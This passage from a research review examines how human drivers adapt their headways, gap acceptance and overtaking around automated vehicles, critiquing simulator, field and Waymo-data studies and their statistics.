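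The cause of that difference is less obvious. Chen and colleagues counted participants as following whenever they were travelling faster than 5 m/s with a vehicle within 200 m ahead. At 90 km/h, 200 m is a time gap of 8 s, so the measure includes people who had only just come up behind someone. When the researchers fitted the IDM to stretches in which a participant had followed the same vehicle closely for at least 15 s, the type of leader made much less difference. They conclude that the type of leader mainly affects how often drivers close up behind a lorry, rather than how they follow once they have. Drivers who change lane early when they see a lorry ahead would produce this pattern.

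The claim that nobody changed their gaps behind lorries has weaker support than the claim about cars. At the lowest level, each person spent only 8 per cent of an eight-minute drive, or less than 40 s, behind lorries, compared with minutes at the highest level. The experiment as a whole could detect fairly small differences between levels, but it had far less data on gaps behind lorries. Near misses also did not become rarer when short gaps did. Participants had a time to collision under 3 s for about 1 per cent of the drive whatever the share of lorries.

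Every lorry in the experiment was automated and none of the cars were, so the longer gaps could be a response to the lorries' size, their automation or the way they drove. The lorries were 15 m long, travelled in groups of two or three, and could link up into closely controlled platoons in the reserved lane. Size seems the most likely reason, since a lorry blocks the view ahead. However, drivers in two naturalistic and instrumented-car studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues followed lorries, vans and light trucks more closely than cars, which the researchers also attributed to the blocked view. Without knowing whether size lengthens or shortens the gap, researchers can't subtract its effect to find the effect of automation. Separating the two would take a simulator experiment that also included human-driven lorries and automated cars.

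The result does not apply directly to the recorded-traffic studies by Li's and Hu's teams, which left out lorries. Chen and colleagues apply it to simulations of mixed traffic, which they argue should give a driver different constants for different types of vehicle ahead.

### Short headways missing from Waymo's data

The way a company processes its recordings could also create or hide a difference in headway. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's motion data with the researchers' own recordings. In January 2023, they filmed driverless taxis carrying paying passengers through Phoenix and Chandler, Arizona, using an 8K camera on a helicopter about 150 m up. They checked the resulting positions against 60 distances measured by hand from the video to estimate the error in their own data. Waymo has not published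 an equivalent error estimate for its data.

Software estimated the vehicle positions in Waymo's data using both earlier and later frames. This gives smooth, unbroken tracks, but it can also smooth out late starts at green lights, hard braking and the small surges of a queue. The 20-second clips are also too short to show a driver settling in behind an AV over several junctions. The state of the traffic lights is unknown or missing in 71.7 per cent of the raw records. Stratification requires separating queues at red lights from ordinary congestion, so an analyst has to infer most of the signals from how the cars moved.

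The researchers first compared cars setting off from traffic lights. They measured headway as the time between one car and the next crossing a line near the junction, and counted only cars that had been standing in the queue. Waymo's data included 1,788 cases of a human driver following another human driver and 73 of a human driver following an AV. The Phoenix videos included 110 and 10, respectively.

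For people following AVs, the two sources did not differ significantly (p = 0.172), but the test was very weak. The researchers used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. With samples of 73 and 10, it reaches significance only if the distributions are about 46 percentage points apart somewhere. A uniform shift would have to be about a second, several times larger than any difference in Waymo's recordings that anyone has reported. Neither this result nor the 73 cases behind it can establish whether Waymo's data correctly represent people following AVs.

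The data included enough cases of one human-driven vehicle following another to compare with a 2005 study by Lin and Thomas, which used traffic cameras to time queues at three American junctions.

| Place in the queue | Headway in the 2005 study | Headway in Waymo's data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2.31 s | 2.89 s | 0.58 s |
| 3rd | 2.11 s | 2.49 s | 0.38 s |
| 4th | 1.99 s | 2.15 s | 0.16 s |
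| 5th | 1.89 s | 2.17 s | 0.28 s |
| 6th | 1.86 s | 2.21 s | 0.35 s |

Waymo's headways are significantly longer than those in the 2005 study at every place in the queue. The gap is at least as large as the 0.15 to 0.2 s difference that analysts of Waymo's data have been trying to measure between drivers behind AVs and drivers behind HVs. Some of the gap may be real, since the 2005 study covers only three junctions and drivers who queued about two decades ago. If the software overstated headways equally behind AVs and HVs, the comparison between them would still hold. If it overstated headways more behind HVs, because it had to estimate their positions from sensor data, drivers would seem to follow AVs more closely when they didn't. The 73 cases are too few to tell which happened.

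Queue position is another possible confounder in the table. The second car in a queue takes longer to follow than the fourth, so the average headway depends on the mix of positions. An AV that stops for an amber light that many people would drive through will be at the head of the queue more often, and the person behind it will more often be second. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people following AVs were second in the queue and the rest were third. Their average headway would be 2.81 s, against 2.67 s for the mix of positions in the HV-following-HV data. Their headways would seem 0.14 s longer even though they drove like everyone else. Correcting for queue position could therefore enlarge a finding of shorter headways behind AVs rather than shrink it.

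The Phoenix observations and Waymo's data differed most clearly in how soon the AVs set off. In Phoenix, the driverless taxis set off almost exactly 2 s after the human-driven car ahead, and no AV in Waymo's data set off that soon. Phoenix had only seven such cases, but they were so alike that the difference is hard to dismiss as chance. Zhang, Chung and colleagues suggest that Waymo's recordings may be inaccurate or may show older, more cautious software. The clips in the public recordings have not changed since Waymo first released them in 2021.

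The researchers also compared how AVs braked to a stop behind another car in the Phoenix and Waymo data. From 775 stops in Waymo's data, they estimated how likely a car was to move from each combination of closing speed, gap and speed to any other in one step of a tenth of a second. They then used those probabilities to score the 38 Phoenix stops and Waymo's own. The average probability of a step was 0.63 for the Phoenix stops and 0.75 for Waymo's, and five of the 38 Phoenix stops had very improbable sequences. Some of this difference was expected, because the probabilities came from the same Waymo stops they were used to score, and because allowing for error in the Phoenix measurements spreads each reading over several combinations, which lowers its score. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a method that adds extra error, records how much the result changes, and extrapolates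 back to no error. The Phoenix stops still fell outside the range of Waymo's, and the researchers conclude that Waymo's data under-represent short headways and abrupt braking.

That matters for the driver behind an AV, who has to react when it stops abruptly. If the recordings show AVs braking more smoothly than AVs on the road now do, a study that simulates a driver following those recorded AVs will overestimate how smoothly AVs drive in practice. It would also miss some of the moments when a follower has the least time to react. Zhang, Chung and colleagues do not attribute the mismatch to the recordings alone. They leave open how much is due to the Phoenix cars' newer software, the different roads, or the fact that an aerial camera records traffic differently from sensors on a car.

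## Driving among many automated vehicles, and whether the effect lasts

The evidence so far mostly concerns one driver and the vehicle ahead. As AVs become common, drivers will also see them in the next lane, in the mirror and further up the road, which could change how closely people follow an ordinary car. In driving simulators, people usually follow more closely when many of the surrounding vehicles are automated. Copying the short gaps AVs keep is the usual explanation, but it can't be the whole one, because people also followed more closely among AVs programmed to leave long gaps. These experiments covered only minutes of driving, so they provide little evidence about the effect of months among AVs.

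### A sense of normal distance

Drivers may judge their following distance partly by what other drivers do, as they do with speed. De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2022), in *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles*, cite a 2011 analysis of traffic speeds that sorted drivers into four groups. The fastest and slowest groups kept to their own pace, while the two groups in between adjusted their speed to nearby vehicles. They also cite a 1993 paper suggesting that this kind of copying depends on how many road users behave in a given way. If so, the effect of AVs should grow with their share of the traffic.

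Gouy, Diels and colleagues, in *Do drivers reduce their headway to a lead vehicle*, studied people driving near platoons, which are lines of electronically linked vehicles that drive very close together. They asked whether people would accept a shorter headway than they prefer to conform to the norm the platoons set. According to Razmi Rad, Farah and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of a dedicated lane for connected and automated vehicles*, participants followed a lead car near platoons spaced at 1 s or 0.3 s. They closed up almost to the smallest headway they were willing to keep, especially near the 0.3 s platoons, but did not go below it.

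Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, used lorries to make the platoons more conspicuous. Thirty people followed a lead vehicle on a simulated motorway beside platoons spaced at 0.3 s or 1.4 s, or with no platoons. Their average and minimum headways were significantly shorter beside the 0.3 s platoons than beside the 1.4 s ones, and they spent more time at headways under 1 s.

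This is the best evidence that drivers copy short gaps, because the platoons were in another lane and could not hold the participants up or determine the gap in front of them. But it does not show that drivers wanted to conform. At 90 km/h, a 0.3 s spacing is 7.5 m, and a 30 m gap may simply look long beside it. Drivers would presumably stop misjudging the gap once the platoon was out of sight, whereas a new sense of what is normal might last.

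### Beside a lane reserved for automated vehicles

Some transport researchers favour giving AVs their own motorway lane, because AVs could form platoons more easily there. Such a lane would also put all the platoons beside the lane used by human drivers.

Schoenmakers, Yang and Farah (2021) tested several ways of separating an AV lane from the neighbouring lane, with 34 drivers aged 20 to 30 in a simulator. Participants driving beside the AV lane followed more closely when it was open or had a painted buffer than when it had a guardrail. According to Razmi Rad and colleagues, headways beside the open and buffered lanes were also significantly shorter than in a drive without AVs, while headways beside the guardrail were only marginally different. They suggest that the guardrail partly hid the AV platoons, so participants had less to copy.

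Driving close to a solid guardrail may also have made people more cautious, which would lengthen their headways even if they could see the platoons clearly. A drive beside a guardrail with no AVs behind it would have separated the two explanations.

Razmi Rad and colleagues ran a larger experiment, in which 51 people each drove three times on a simulated three-lane Dutch motorway with a 100 km/h limit. In one drive, all the other cars were human-driven and kept headways of 2 to 4 s. In another, 43 per cent were AVs, which travelled in platoons of two or three and could use any lane. In the remaining drive, the platoons kept to a dedicated left lane, marked by signs and a painted buffer. Vehicles within a platoon were 0.3 s apart, and the platoons were 2 s apart. Every lane carried the same flow in all three drives.

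Headways were 0.128 s shorter in the dedicated-lane drive than in the all-human drive (p = 0.029), or 3.6 m at 100 km/h. The 95 per cent range is about 0.01 to 0.24 s. Headways in mixed traffic did not differ significantly overall. The number of readings in each category followed the same pattern.

| Drive | Readings within 3 s of the car ahead | Share of those within 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven | 71% | 36% |
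| 43% AVs, any lane | 59% | 33% |
| 43% AVs, dedicated lane | 83% | 43% |

The average probably understates the change, because it includes only headways of 3 s or less. A driver who shortened their headway from 4 s to 2.5 s would be left out of the all-human average but would add a fairly long headway to the dedicated-lane average.

Razmi Rad and colleagues also report a difference of 0.058 s. This is how much more following gaps shortened in the middle lane, next to the platoons, than in the slow lane, not the total effect. In the same regression, people in the middle lane in mixed traffic followed 0.249 s further back, a result that Razmi Rad and colleagues do not discuss.

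Both lane figures have p-values below 0.001, but these are misleading. The regression used 748,866 readings from 51 people, recorded at 50 a second, so consecutive readings are nearly identical. The model allows for differences in how each person responds to each drive, so the margin of error for the 0.128 s difference is reasonable. But it doesn't allow for differences in how people respond to each lane, so for the lane figures it treats those readings as separate evidence.

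Razmi Rad and colleagues' regression shows that highly educated drivers kept longer headways in all three drives. It has no term that would allow the effect of the dedicated lane to vary with education, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that these drivers did not adapt to the lane, perhaps because they understood the technology better.

### Surrounded by automated vehicles

De Zwart and colleagues had participants drive the same route three times, with AVs making up none, half or all of the other traffic, in random order. The AVs kept headways of 0.5 s, compared with 1.1 s for the simulated human drivers, and their speed varied less. Vehicle colours were random, so participants couldn't use them to pick out the AVs. Of 32 people recruited, 15 felt too sick to finish.

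On a straight stretch at cruising speed, participants kept significantly shorter headways and distances when there were more AVs, and their speed was closer to that of the car ahead. The team's journal paper, *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (2023), describes the same pattern and attributes it to social contagion.

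Other explanations are possible. When there were more AVs, participants drove faster on average and followed steadier vehicles, and both can shorten headways without any change in habits. An AV that keeps 0.5 s behind the vehicle ahead would also tailgate the participant, about 7 m behind at 50 km/h, and some people would respond by moving closer to the vehicle in front of them.

De Zwart and colleagues' other test, at a traffic light, avoids most of these problems. The participant waited with two vehicles in the next lane. AVs set off 0.1 s after the light turned green, and simulated human drivers after 1.6 s. Participants pressed the accelerator and reached their maximum acceleration sooner when their neighbours were AVs. The neighbours were not in the participant's way, so this looks like a real response to the next lane. However, participants may have taken the neighbours' movement as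 a cue that the light had changed, especially if they were looking elsewhere, rather than as a norm to follow.

Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022), in *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, had eighteen people drive a moving-base simulator in Gothenburg, on a simulated three-lane road with a 90 km/h limit. The surrounding cars were either all black human-style cars or all red AVs. The AVs were set to stay at least 1.6 s behind the car ahead, and the human-style cars at least 1.0 s. The AVs also kept to the speed limit and changed lanes less readily.

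| Participants' average | Among human-style cars | Among AVs |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap, main road | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
| Time gap, joining from the on-ramp | 2.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Lane changes, main road | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Lane changes, joining from the on-ramp | 1.7 | 1.2 |

On the main road, participants among AVs that kept longer gaps left longer gaps themselves, as expected if drivers copy the cars around them. On the on-ramp, participants' gaps were a second shorter among AVs, even though the AVs averaged longer gaps (3.3 s) than the human-style cars (2.9 s). Aramrattana and colleagues suggest that the AVs crowded into the right-hand lane at a slow, steady speed, while the human-style cars tended to move to faster lanes. A driver joining among AVs therefore had to squeeze in between two of them.

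These averages are less reliable than they look, partly because the drives were short, about three minutes on the main road and one on the on-ramp. Aramrattana and colleagues compared each person's readings in the two kinds of traffic and did not test the average differences across the 18 people. Time gaps differed significantly in 34 of 36 comparisons, but readings taken moments apart are not independent, which is also the weakness in Razmi Rad's lane figures. Two drives by the same person in identical traffic would probably differ "significantly" as well. *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) cites the result as showing that 90 per cent of drivers adapted, which is too strong. In every scenario, some participants moved closer and others dropped back.

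### Copying or constraint

If drivers copy the traffic around them, they should follow more closely among AVs that leave short gaps and less closely among AVs that leave long ones. If the traffic only constrains them, the AVs' spacing should matter less than whether the AVs block them. Experiments with cautious AVs are the most useful test because the two explanations predict different results.

Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues describe a simulator study by Vanessa Stange and others in which cautious AVs kept headways of at least 2.75 s and human-driven cars at least 1.2 s. As the share of AVs rose from 0 to 75 per cent, participants' average headway and speed both fell. If they had copied the AVs, their headways would have lengthened. The lower speed suggests that participants were catching up with slower vehicles and waiting behind them.

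Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) compared aggressive and cautious AVs directly, using 160 drivers in a motorway simulator. The table gives the change in average headway compared with traffic without AVs.

| Share of AVs | Among aggressive AVs | Among cautious AVs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11.1% | −9.9% |
| 50% | −8.6% | −16.6% |
| 75% | −13.2% | −17.3% |

At the two higher shares of AVs, people reduced their gap to the car ahead more when the AVs were cautious than when they were aggressive. This contradicts the idea that drivers simply copy AVs, which would also predict that the effect grows steadily as aggressive AVs become more common. Drivers' speed relative to the car ahead also varied less, by 4.5 to 6.2 per cent, whichever driving style the AVs had and whether or not participants could recognise them.

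The researchers then used structural equation modelling, which estimates chains of influence among variables, and concluded that drivers' perceived stress and comfort accounted for part of the effect on headway. But it is hard to tell from the model whether comfort led drivers to follow more closely or whether following closely without incident made them more comfortable.

Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues (2025) show that headways can shrink without drivers copying other vehicles. They simulated a 12 km, two-lane motorway in which formulas controlled all the vehicles and did not represent trust, fear or a sense of what is normal. They calibrated the simulated human drivers on a simulator experiment with 160 people, apparently the same experiment, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Aggressive AVs aimed for a headway of 1 s and cautious ones for 3 s.

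Their headways still fell as the share of AVs rose, for both kinds of AV. Headways differed significantly between the two kinds only at a 75 per cent share, and by just 0.035 s. The effect was modest, as the share of AVs explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in headway. The effect probably arose partly because both kinds of AV kept to the 130 km/h limit, so simulated drivers who wanted to go faster would have caught up with either.

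The simulated drivers followed the same rules throughout, so these changes came from the situations the drivers met, although the researchers call the changes "behavioral adaptation". Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated lorries, average gaps grew because people spent more time behind lorries.

The flow in a lane also fixes the average headway, which is 2.4 s at 1,500 vehicles an hour. If half of those vehicles are AVs that keep 2.75 s, the human drivers must average 2.05 s. If three-quarters are AVs, the human drivers must average 1.35 s, or the lane will carry fewer vehicles. Tight platoons lengthen the average headway of the other vehicles. At the same flow, if 43 per cent of the vehicles are AVs in platoons of two or three, and those behind a platoon leader keep 0.3 s, all the other vehicles, including the leaders, average about 3.1 s.

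The platoons took little time to pass, which left more open road between them. That may be why Razmi Rad's participants spent less time close behind another car in mixed traffic than in all-human traffic. If participants were copying the platoons, the extra space could have hidden it.

However, the arithmetic can't explain Stange's result on its own, because it applies to a lane full of people, and a single participant in a simulator can hang back as far as they like. That participant is more likely to be constrained by a slow car ahead that is hard to pass.

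Razmi Rad's dedicated lane could have created that constraint too, because it left human drivers with two lanes instead of three. But participants had rarely used the left lane in the other drives, so losing it probably mattered little, and the result fits copying better than constraint. However, the researchers also told participants before the dedicated-lane drive that platoons would be in the left lane, whereas in mixed traffic participants could not tell the AVs from other cars. Some of the 0.128 s may therefore be a response to knowing that AVs were there, or to guessing what the experiment was about.

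A cleaner test would keep everything in the participant's own lane the same and vary only the spacing in the next lane, from much shorter than the participant's usual headway to much longer. If people dropped back beside widely spaced AVs, constraint could not explain it. Gouy's experiments came closest to this design, but their widest platoon spacing was 1.4 s, roughly the headway many people already keep.

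### From one drive to the next

The practice effect that Reddy and colleagues found in their simulator may also have affected Razmi Rad and colleagues' results, because the all-human drive always came first and only the order of the other two varied. When participants returned to the slow lane after overtaking, the gaps they accepted, measured from the car ahead to the car behind, averaged 3.96 s in the all-human drive. The gaps were 0.43 s shorter in the dedicated-lane drive but also 0.36 s shorter in mixed traffic, which is consistent with practice. Razmi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have grown more comfortable with the simulator.

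Practice is a weaker explanation for the other results. In the dedicated-lane drive, gaps were 0.58 s shorter for joining from on-ramps and 0.38 s shorter for moving towards an exit, but they did not change significantly in mixed traffic. Headways followed the same pattern. Since the two drives came in random order, practice should have affected both drives about equally. However, the extra open road in mixed traffic could have cancelled out a practice effect on headways there.

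De Zwart and colleagues shuffled the order of all three drives, and Aramrattana and colleagues balanced the order of their four, so practice should not favour AVs in either study. However, many of Aramrattana's participants said afterwards that the scenarios were too short.

Gouy's 2014 experiment is the only one here that tested whether the effect lasts after drivers leave the platoons. Driving beside one kind of platoon did not change how people later drove beside the other. Gouy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the effect does not last. If they are right, the influence of platoons on a whole journey depends on how much of it drivers spend beside them. A driver who kept a headway 0.13 s shorter beside a dedicated lane for a fifth of the journey would shorten their average headway over the whole journey by less than 0.03 s.

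The result doesn't rule out slower learning, because a few minutes beside a platoon is too short a time to replace a habit built up over years of driving. Even if the effect lasts only while AVs are in sight, it would rarely stop on a road where most vehicles are AVs.

### Weeks, months and robotaxi cities

Experience could strengthen the effect or weaken it. Drivers who see short gaps every day may come to regard them as normal. Those who first followed an AV closely out of curiosity may lose interest. Drivers may also learn how AVs behave, such as how early they brake, and adjust in ways that don't appear in a first encounter.

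Stange, Kühn and Vollrath noted in *Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic* (2020) that most drivers had no experience with Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the person inside to take over. Schmidt and Vollrath say in *Behavioral Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic* that motorway research has mainly examined single, brief first encounters with these cars, and that there are practically no results beyond those. They describe a longitudinal simulator study, funded by the German Research Foundation since 2023, that addresses this gap.

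The project examines whether people who have met Level 3 cars adjust their expectations and so avoid dangerous reactions in later encounters. It also examines whether people learn from the example of law-abiding AVs and obey the rules more even when no AV is nearby. This second effect would be a lasting change of norm, which Gouy and colleagues did not find with platoons. Schmidt and Vollrath also vary whether the cars carry an external label. They expect that a label could help people learn but could also reinforce negative reactions.

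Cities with many robotaxis are a good place to study longer exposure, because some residents encounter AVs every day. The public recordings discussed earlier are too old to show its effect, but they could serve as a baseline for newer recordings from the same streets.

Such a comparison would need a control group of people following human-driven cars, since traffic and driving habits may change for other reasons. It would also have to account for changes in the AVs' software, which may be why the driverless taxis filmed in Phoenix set off sooner than the AVs in Waymo's data. If people now follow robotaxis more closely than in the early recordings, they may have become used to robotaxis, or the robotaxis may have become easier to follow. Filming each follower behind human-driven cars as well, on the same roads and in the same month, would help to separate these two explanations.

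## Pulling out, turning and overtaking when the other vehicle is automated

A driver who pulls out in front of an AV relies on it to keep the two cars apart, so beliefs about AVs should matter more here than when following one. In two experiments, people accepted smaller gaps ahead of an AV, though in one of them only when they were in a hurry. In two others, the type of vehicle made little or no difference. Some teams told participants that AVs drive cautiously and others did not, but this proposed explanation for the mixed results fits them poorly.

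### Estimating a critical gap

To estimate a critical gap, researchers pool many decisions and fit a logit model, a curve that gives the probability of accepting a gap of a given length. Suppose the fitted curve is

z = −7.5 + 1.5 × (gap in seconds) + 0.75 × (1 if the approaching car is an AV, 0 if not)

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Gap | Share accepted ahead of an HV | Share accepted ahead of an AV |
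|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 5% | 10% |
| 4 s | 18% | 32% |
| 5 s | 50% | 68% |
| 6 s | 82% | 90% |
| 7 s | 95% | 98% |

The critical gap is usually estimated as the gap length that drivers accept half the time, which is where z = 0. This gives 7.5 ÷ 1.5 = 5.0 s ahead of an HV and 6.75 ÷ 1.5 = 4.5 s ahead of an AV. Dividing the AV term by the gap term (0.75 ÷ 1.5 = 0.5 s) gives the effect of automation in seconds, so readers can compare a study that reports percentages with one that reports critical gaps.

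Pooling decisions biases the estimate towards cautious drivers unless the model gives each person a separate baseline. A driver who refuses nine gaps and takes the tenth contributes ten decisions, while a driver who takes the first gap contributes only one.

### Smaller gaps on a Dutch road

Soni and colleagues avoided the estimation problem by asking drivers to show their critical gap. Before each run of the Rozenburg field test, the participant waited in a car park beside the road while the Toyota Prius approached in the far lane at 40 km/h. He lowered his hand at the last moment when he would still have pulled out in front of it, but for safety he did not pull out. The researchers calculated the gap from the Prius's distance and speed at that moment.

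The participants indicated smaller gaps when the Prius looked automated (p = 0.001, on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the drivers' differences by size and compares the ranks in each direction). If the researchers applied the test to one average per driver and vehicle, as the description suggests, at least 15 of the 18 men indicated a smaller gap ahead of the apparent AV. Coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided less than 1 per cent of the time. The men had split evenly when following the same car, as described earlier.

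Before their last three AV runs, nine of the men read that the car avoided risks, could fully detect its surroundings and could predict what other road users would do. Eight read that the car could not always detect its surroundings, which sometimes led to unsafe situations. One received no information because of a technical problem.

| Group | Average critical gap ahead of the AV, before the information | After the information |
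|---|---|---|
| Positive information | 8.82 s | 7.59 s |
| Negative information | 6.72 s | 6.54 s |

The 1.23 s drop in the positive group corresponds to about 14 m at 40 km/h. The change from the last AV run before the information to the first one after it was significant in that group (p = 0.04) but not in the negative group (p = 0.31).

The table also shows that the two groups' gaps already differed by 2.1 s before anyone had read anything, which is more than either group's gaps changed afterwards. This makes the groups hard to compare, because the positive group started with unusually long gaps that had more room to shrink. No group continued without new information, so we can't tell how much the gaps would have shrunk with repetition alone. With nine people in one group and eight in the other, the comparison would probably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations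 or more.

Practice may also have affected the main comparison between the AV and the HV. Every participant began with a trial run in which the Prius was an HV, and then met it as an HV three more times. Without the trial runs, eighteen men could provide at most 54 critical gaps ahead of the HV. The analysis has 69, so it must include most of the trial runs. If a man's first gap was 2 s longer because the task was new, his HV average would be half a second longer.

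A second test compared the HV runs with only the AV runs made before the drivers received the information. Its test statistic was 5.2, but 18 pairs can give at most 3.7, even if all 18 drivers change in the same direction. The researchers seem to have paired individual runs, which counts each man several times. Reddy, Farah and van Arem published the data in *Field test dataset on human driven vehicles' behaviour in mixed traffic* (2025), so others could repeat the comparison with one average per driver and no trial runs.

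The men also seem to have signalled which gaps felt comfortable, not the smallest they would have taken in traffic. Their averages of 6.5 to 8.8 s are well above the rules of thumb of 4 s to merge and 6 s to cross. They were in no danger if they lowered their hands too late.

The overtaking part of the experiment is useful because the men actually drove the manoeuvre. After about a kilometre of following, the Prius slowed from 60 to 40 km/h, and the participant usually overtook. When he moved back into the lane ahead of the AV, he left an average headway of 1.7 s before any information and 1.3 s after positive information (p = 0.007), or about 19 m and 14 m at 40 km/h. Negative information made no difference. Nothing else about the overtaking changed significantly, including its duration, the sideways distance between the cars and the headway at the start. Among men who had followed the AV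 for a while before accelerating past, the headway on moving back in also shrank from one encounter to the next, which again could be practice.

Trust doesn't explain the smaller gaps well, because the average trust rating was the same for both versions of the Prius. Men who reported more trust in the approaching car did indicate smaller gaps, but the correlation was similar for both versions. Among the more aggressive drivers it was −0.34 for the AV and −0.33 for the HV, and among the less aggressive it was −0.37 and −0.32.

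### Drivers who knew that AVs were cautious

In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations*, Trende, Unni and colleagues (2019) tested whether drivers exploit AVs. They told 17 people, with an average age of 26, that AVs were defensively programmed to avoid collisions. In a simulator, each participant then stopped at a series of stop signs and waited to join traffic moving at 50 km/h. Only one gap in each stream was wide enough to enter, and entering it would force the next car to brake. In each block of ten junctions, the next car was an AV at five and an HV at the other five, and both behaved identically. In one block, participants could earn extra money by finishing within a time limit.

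| Condition | Gaps accepted ahead of an AV | Gaps accepted ahead of an HV |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 27.1% | 34.1% |
| Time limit | 89.0% | 69.4% |

When participants were in a hurry, they went ahead of the AV far more often (p = 0.002). Without a time limit they did so slightly less often, but that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3, same test), so the information alone didn't make people bolder.

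Trende and colleagues did not vary the length of the gap, so these estimates use the invented slope from the logit example. Under time pressure, the difference is equivalent to a critical gap about 0.85 s shorter ahead of the AV than ahead of an HV. By the same estimate, time pressure shortened the critical gap ahead of an HV by about a second.

The p-value was calculated as if the 168 decisions made under time pressure were independent, although they came from 17 people. Trende and colleagues point out that their participants' confidence was unjustified, since the AVs in the simulator did not drive especially cautiously. On a real road, this mistake would matter if the AV reacted late or its sensors failed.

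A larger British trial gave its participants similar information and found much less. *Driver responses to encountering automated vehicles in an urban environment* (2017), by the transport research company TRL, describes a simulator study of 60 drivers aged 23 to 69. The study was for GATEway, a project on automated transport in Greenwich, London. An information sheet told the drivers that AVs avoid risks and obey traffic laws, and showed them how to recognise one by its roof sensor.

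In the junction task, the participant waited at a give-way line while 20 cars passed from the right at 32 km/h. The gaps between the cars grew from 0.5 to 6.5 s in half-second steps. AVs made up either 20 or 80 per cent of the cars, and their sensors were mounted either conspicuously on a rack or directly on the roof. As in the German study, AVs and HVs behaved identically.

Participants accepted an average gap of 4.62 s when a fifth of the cars were AVs and 4.42 s when four-fifths were (p = 0.04). The cars travelled less than 2 m in the 0.2 s between these averages. The gaps grew in half-second steps, so the difference would be the same if two in five participants had accepted a gap one step earlier.

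TRL found no significant difference between the gaps people accepted ahead of AVs and those they accepted ahead of HVs, whereas drivers exploiting AVs should have accepted shorter gaps ahead of them. Participants also pulled out in front of AVs roughly in proportion to their share of traffic. When AVs were a fifth of the traffic, they were 16 to 20 per cent of the cars that people pulled out in front of, and when they were four-fifths, they were 82 to 83 per cent. The length of gap accepted did not depend on how conspicuous the sensors were.

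The comparison between AVs and other cars was weak, however, because participants chose which car to pull out in front of. There were few AVs in the traffic, so only about ten people in each condition pulled out in front of one. TRL accepts that the trial might have missed a small effect.

Most participants said afterwards that they had judged the size of the gap and the speed of the traffic. A few felt more confident about pulling out ahead of an AV, and some said they might do so if they were in a hurry, as Trende's participants did. TRL set no time limit. Its participants also scored high for patient and careful driving on a questionnaire, so few of them may have been inclined to take advantage of AVs.

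In TRL's second task, each participant drove behind a slow car on a dual carriageway while two faster cars came past in the overtaking lane. The participant could pull out between the two or wait for both to pass. The second faster car, which would have to react if the participant pulled out, was either an HV or an AV.

| Car behind the gap | Drives in which the participant pulled out between the two cars |
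|---|---|
| HV | 9 of 120 |
| AV with a sensor mounted directly on the roof | 15 of 120 |
| AV with a conspicuous sensor | 21 of 120 |

People pulled out more than twice as often ahead of the conspicuous AV as ahead of the HV (21 times against 9). TRL considered the numbers too small to test. The difference would have a p-value of about 0.02 if every drive were independent, but a few people pulled out on at least four of their six drives while most did so once or never, so the evidence comes from a handful of drivers. Those who often pulled out generally said the type of vehicle had not influenced them, and some participants recognised the AV only after it had passed.

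### Overtaking towards an oncoming AV

Drivers overtaking on a two-lane road must judge a gap in the oncoming traffic, and a mistake could cause a head-on collision. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) studied this decision in a simulator with 30 people aged 18 to 35. The researchers told participants nothing about how AVs behave.

The car ahead of each participant slowed to 45 km/h, and the participant moved out to look past it. An oncoming vehicle appeared 240 or 280 m away, with 6 or 10 s until the two would meet. In one session of about 45 minutes, every oncoming vehicle was an AV. In the other, participants believed the experimenter was driving the oncoming car. He sat beside them at a disconnected second simulator while the same software controlled it. Mohammad and colleagues call this a "reverse Wizard-of-Oz" setup because participants mistook a machine for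 a human driver.

Participants were no more likely to overtake when the oncoming vehicle was an AV (p = 0.29), and they took about as long to decide. In the team's logit model, an average participant in average conditions had an estimated 44 per cent probability of overtaking with an oncoming AV and 47 per cent with an oncoming HV. The 95 per cent range for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points lower with the HV to 9 points higher.

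With nearly 3,500 decisions, this experiment rules out more than most null results in this field. Its results make it unlikely that the average driver is much bolder towards AVs, and they rule out a difference of 20 points like the one in Trende's timed block. Different people could still respond in opposite ways, and the researchers did find substantial differences between individuals.

The researchers expressed each variable in standard deviations. The arrival times were 6 and 10 s, so one standard deviation was 2 s, and each extra second until the cars would meet added 0.29 to z. The vehicle term was 0.12, so an oncoming AV had about the same effect as shortening the arrival time by 0.4 s, if it had any effect.

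Each session used only one kind of vehicle, so participants knew before every trial which kind was coming. Mohammad and colleagues did this to simplify the experiment, and they acknowledge that it may have hidden a bias that appears while someone is deciding. With no contrast between vehicles within a session, participants may have settled into one way of judging gaps and carried it into the next.

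Mixing the vehicles would have been difficult, though, because at 240 m a roof sensor 30 cm tall covers less than a tenth of a degree, perhaps a pixel or two on a simulator screen. Participants who had to recognise the AV from its appearance would probably have made their decision before they could tell what it was. Real drivers on a country road would have the same difficulty.

In some trials the oncoming car also braked for 2 s and then returned to its original speed, which tested whether an AV could signal that it was giving way. Braking at 2.5 or 5 m/s² made no difference to how often people overtook. Mohammad and colleagues cite an earlier left-turn experiment in which a similar slowdown did make people more willing to go, but the oncoming car in that experiment was 80 m away. In the overtaking experiment it was at least 240 m away, so participants may not have noticed the braking. Afterwards,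 participants were moderately confident that the AV and the HV had behaved differently, although their behaviour was identical.

### Whether information makes the difference

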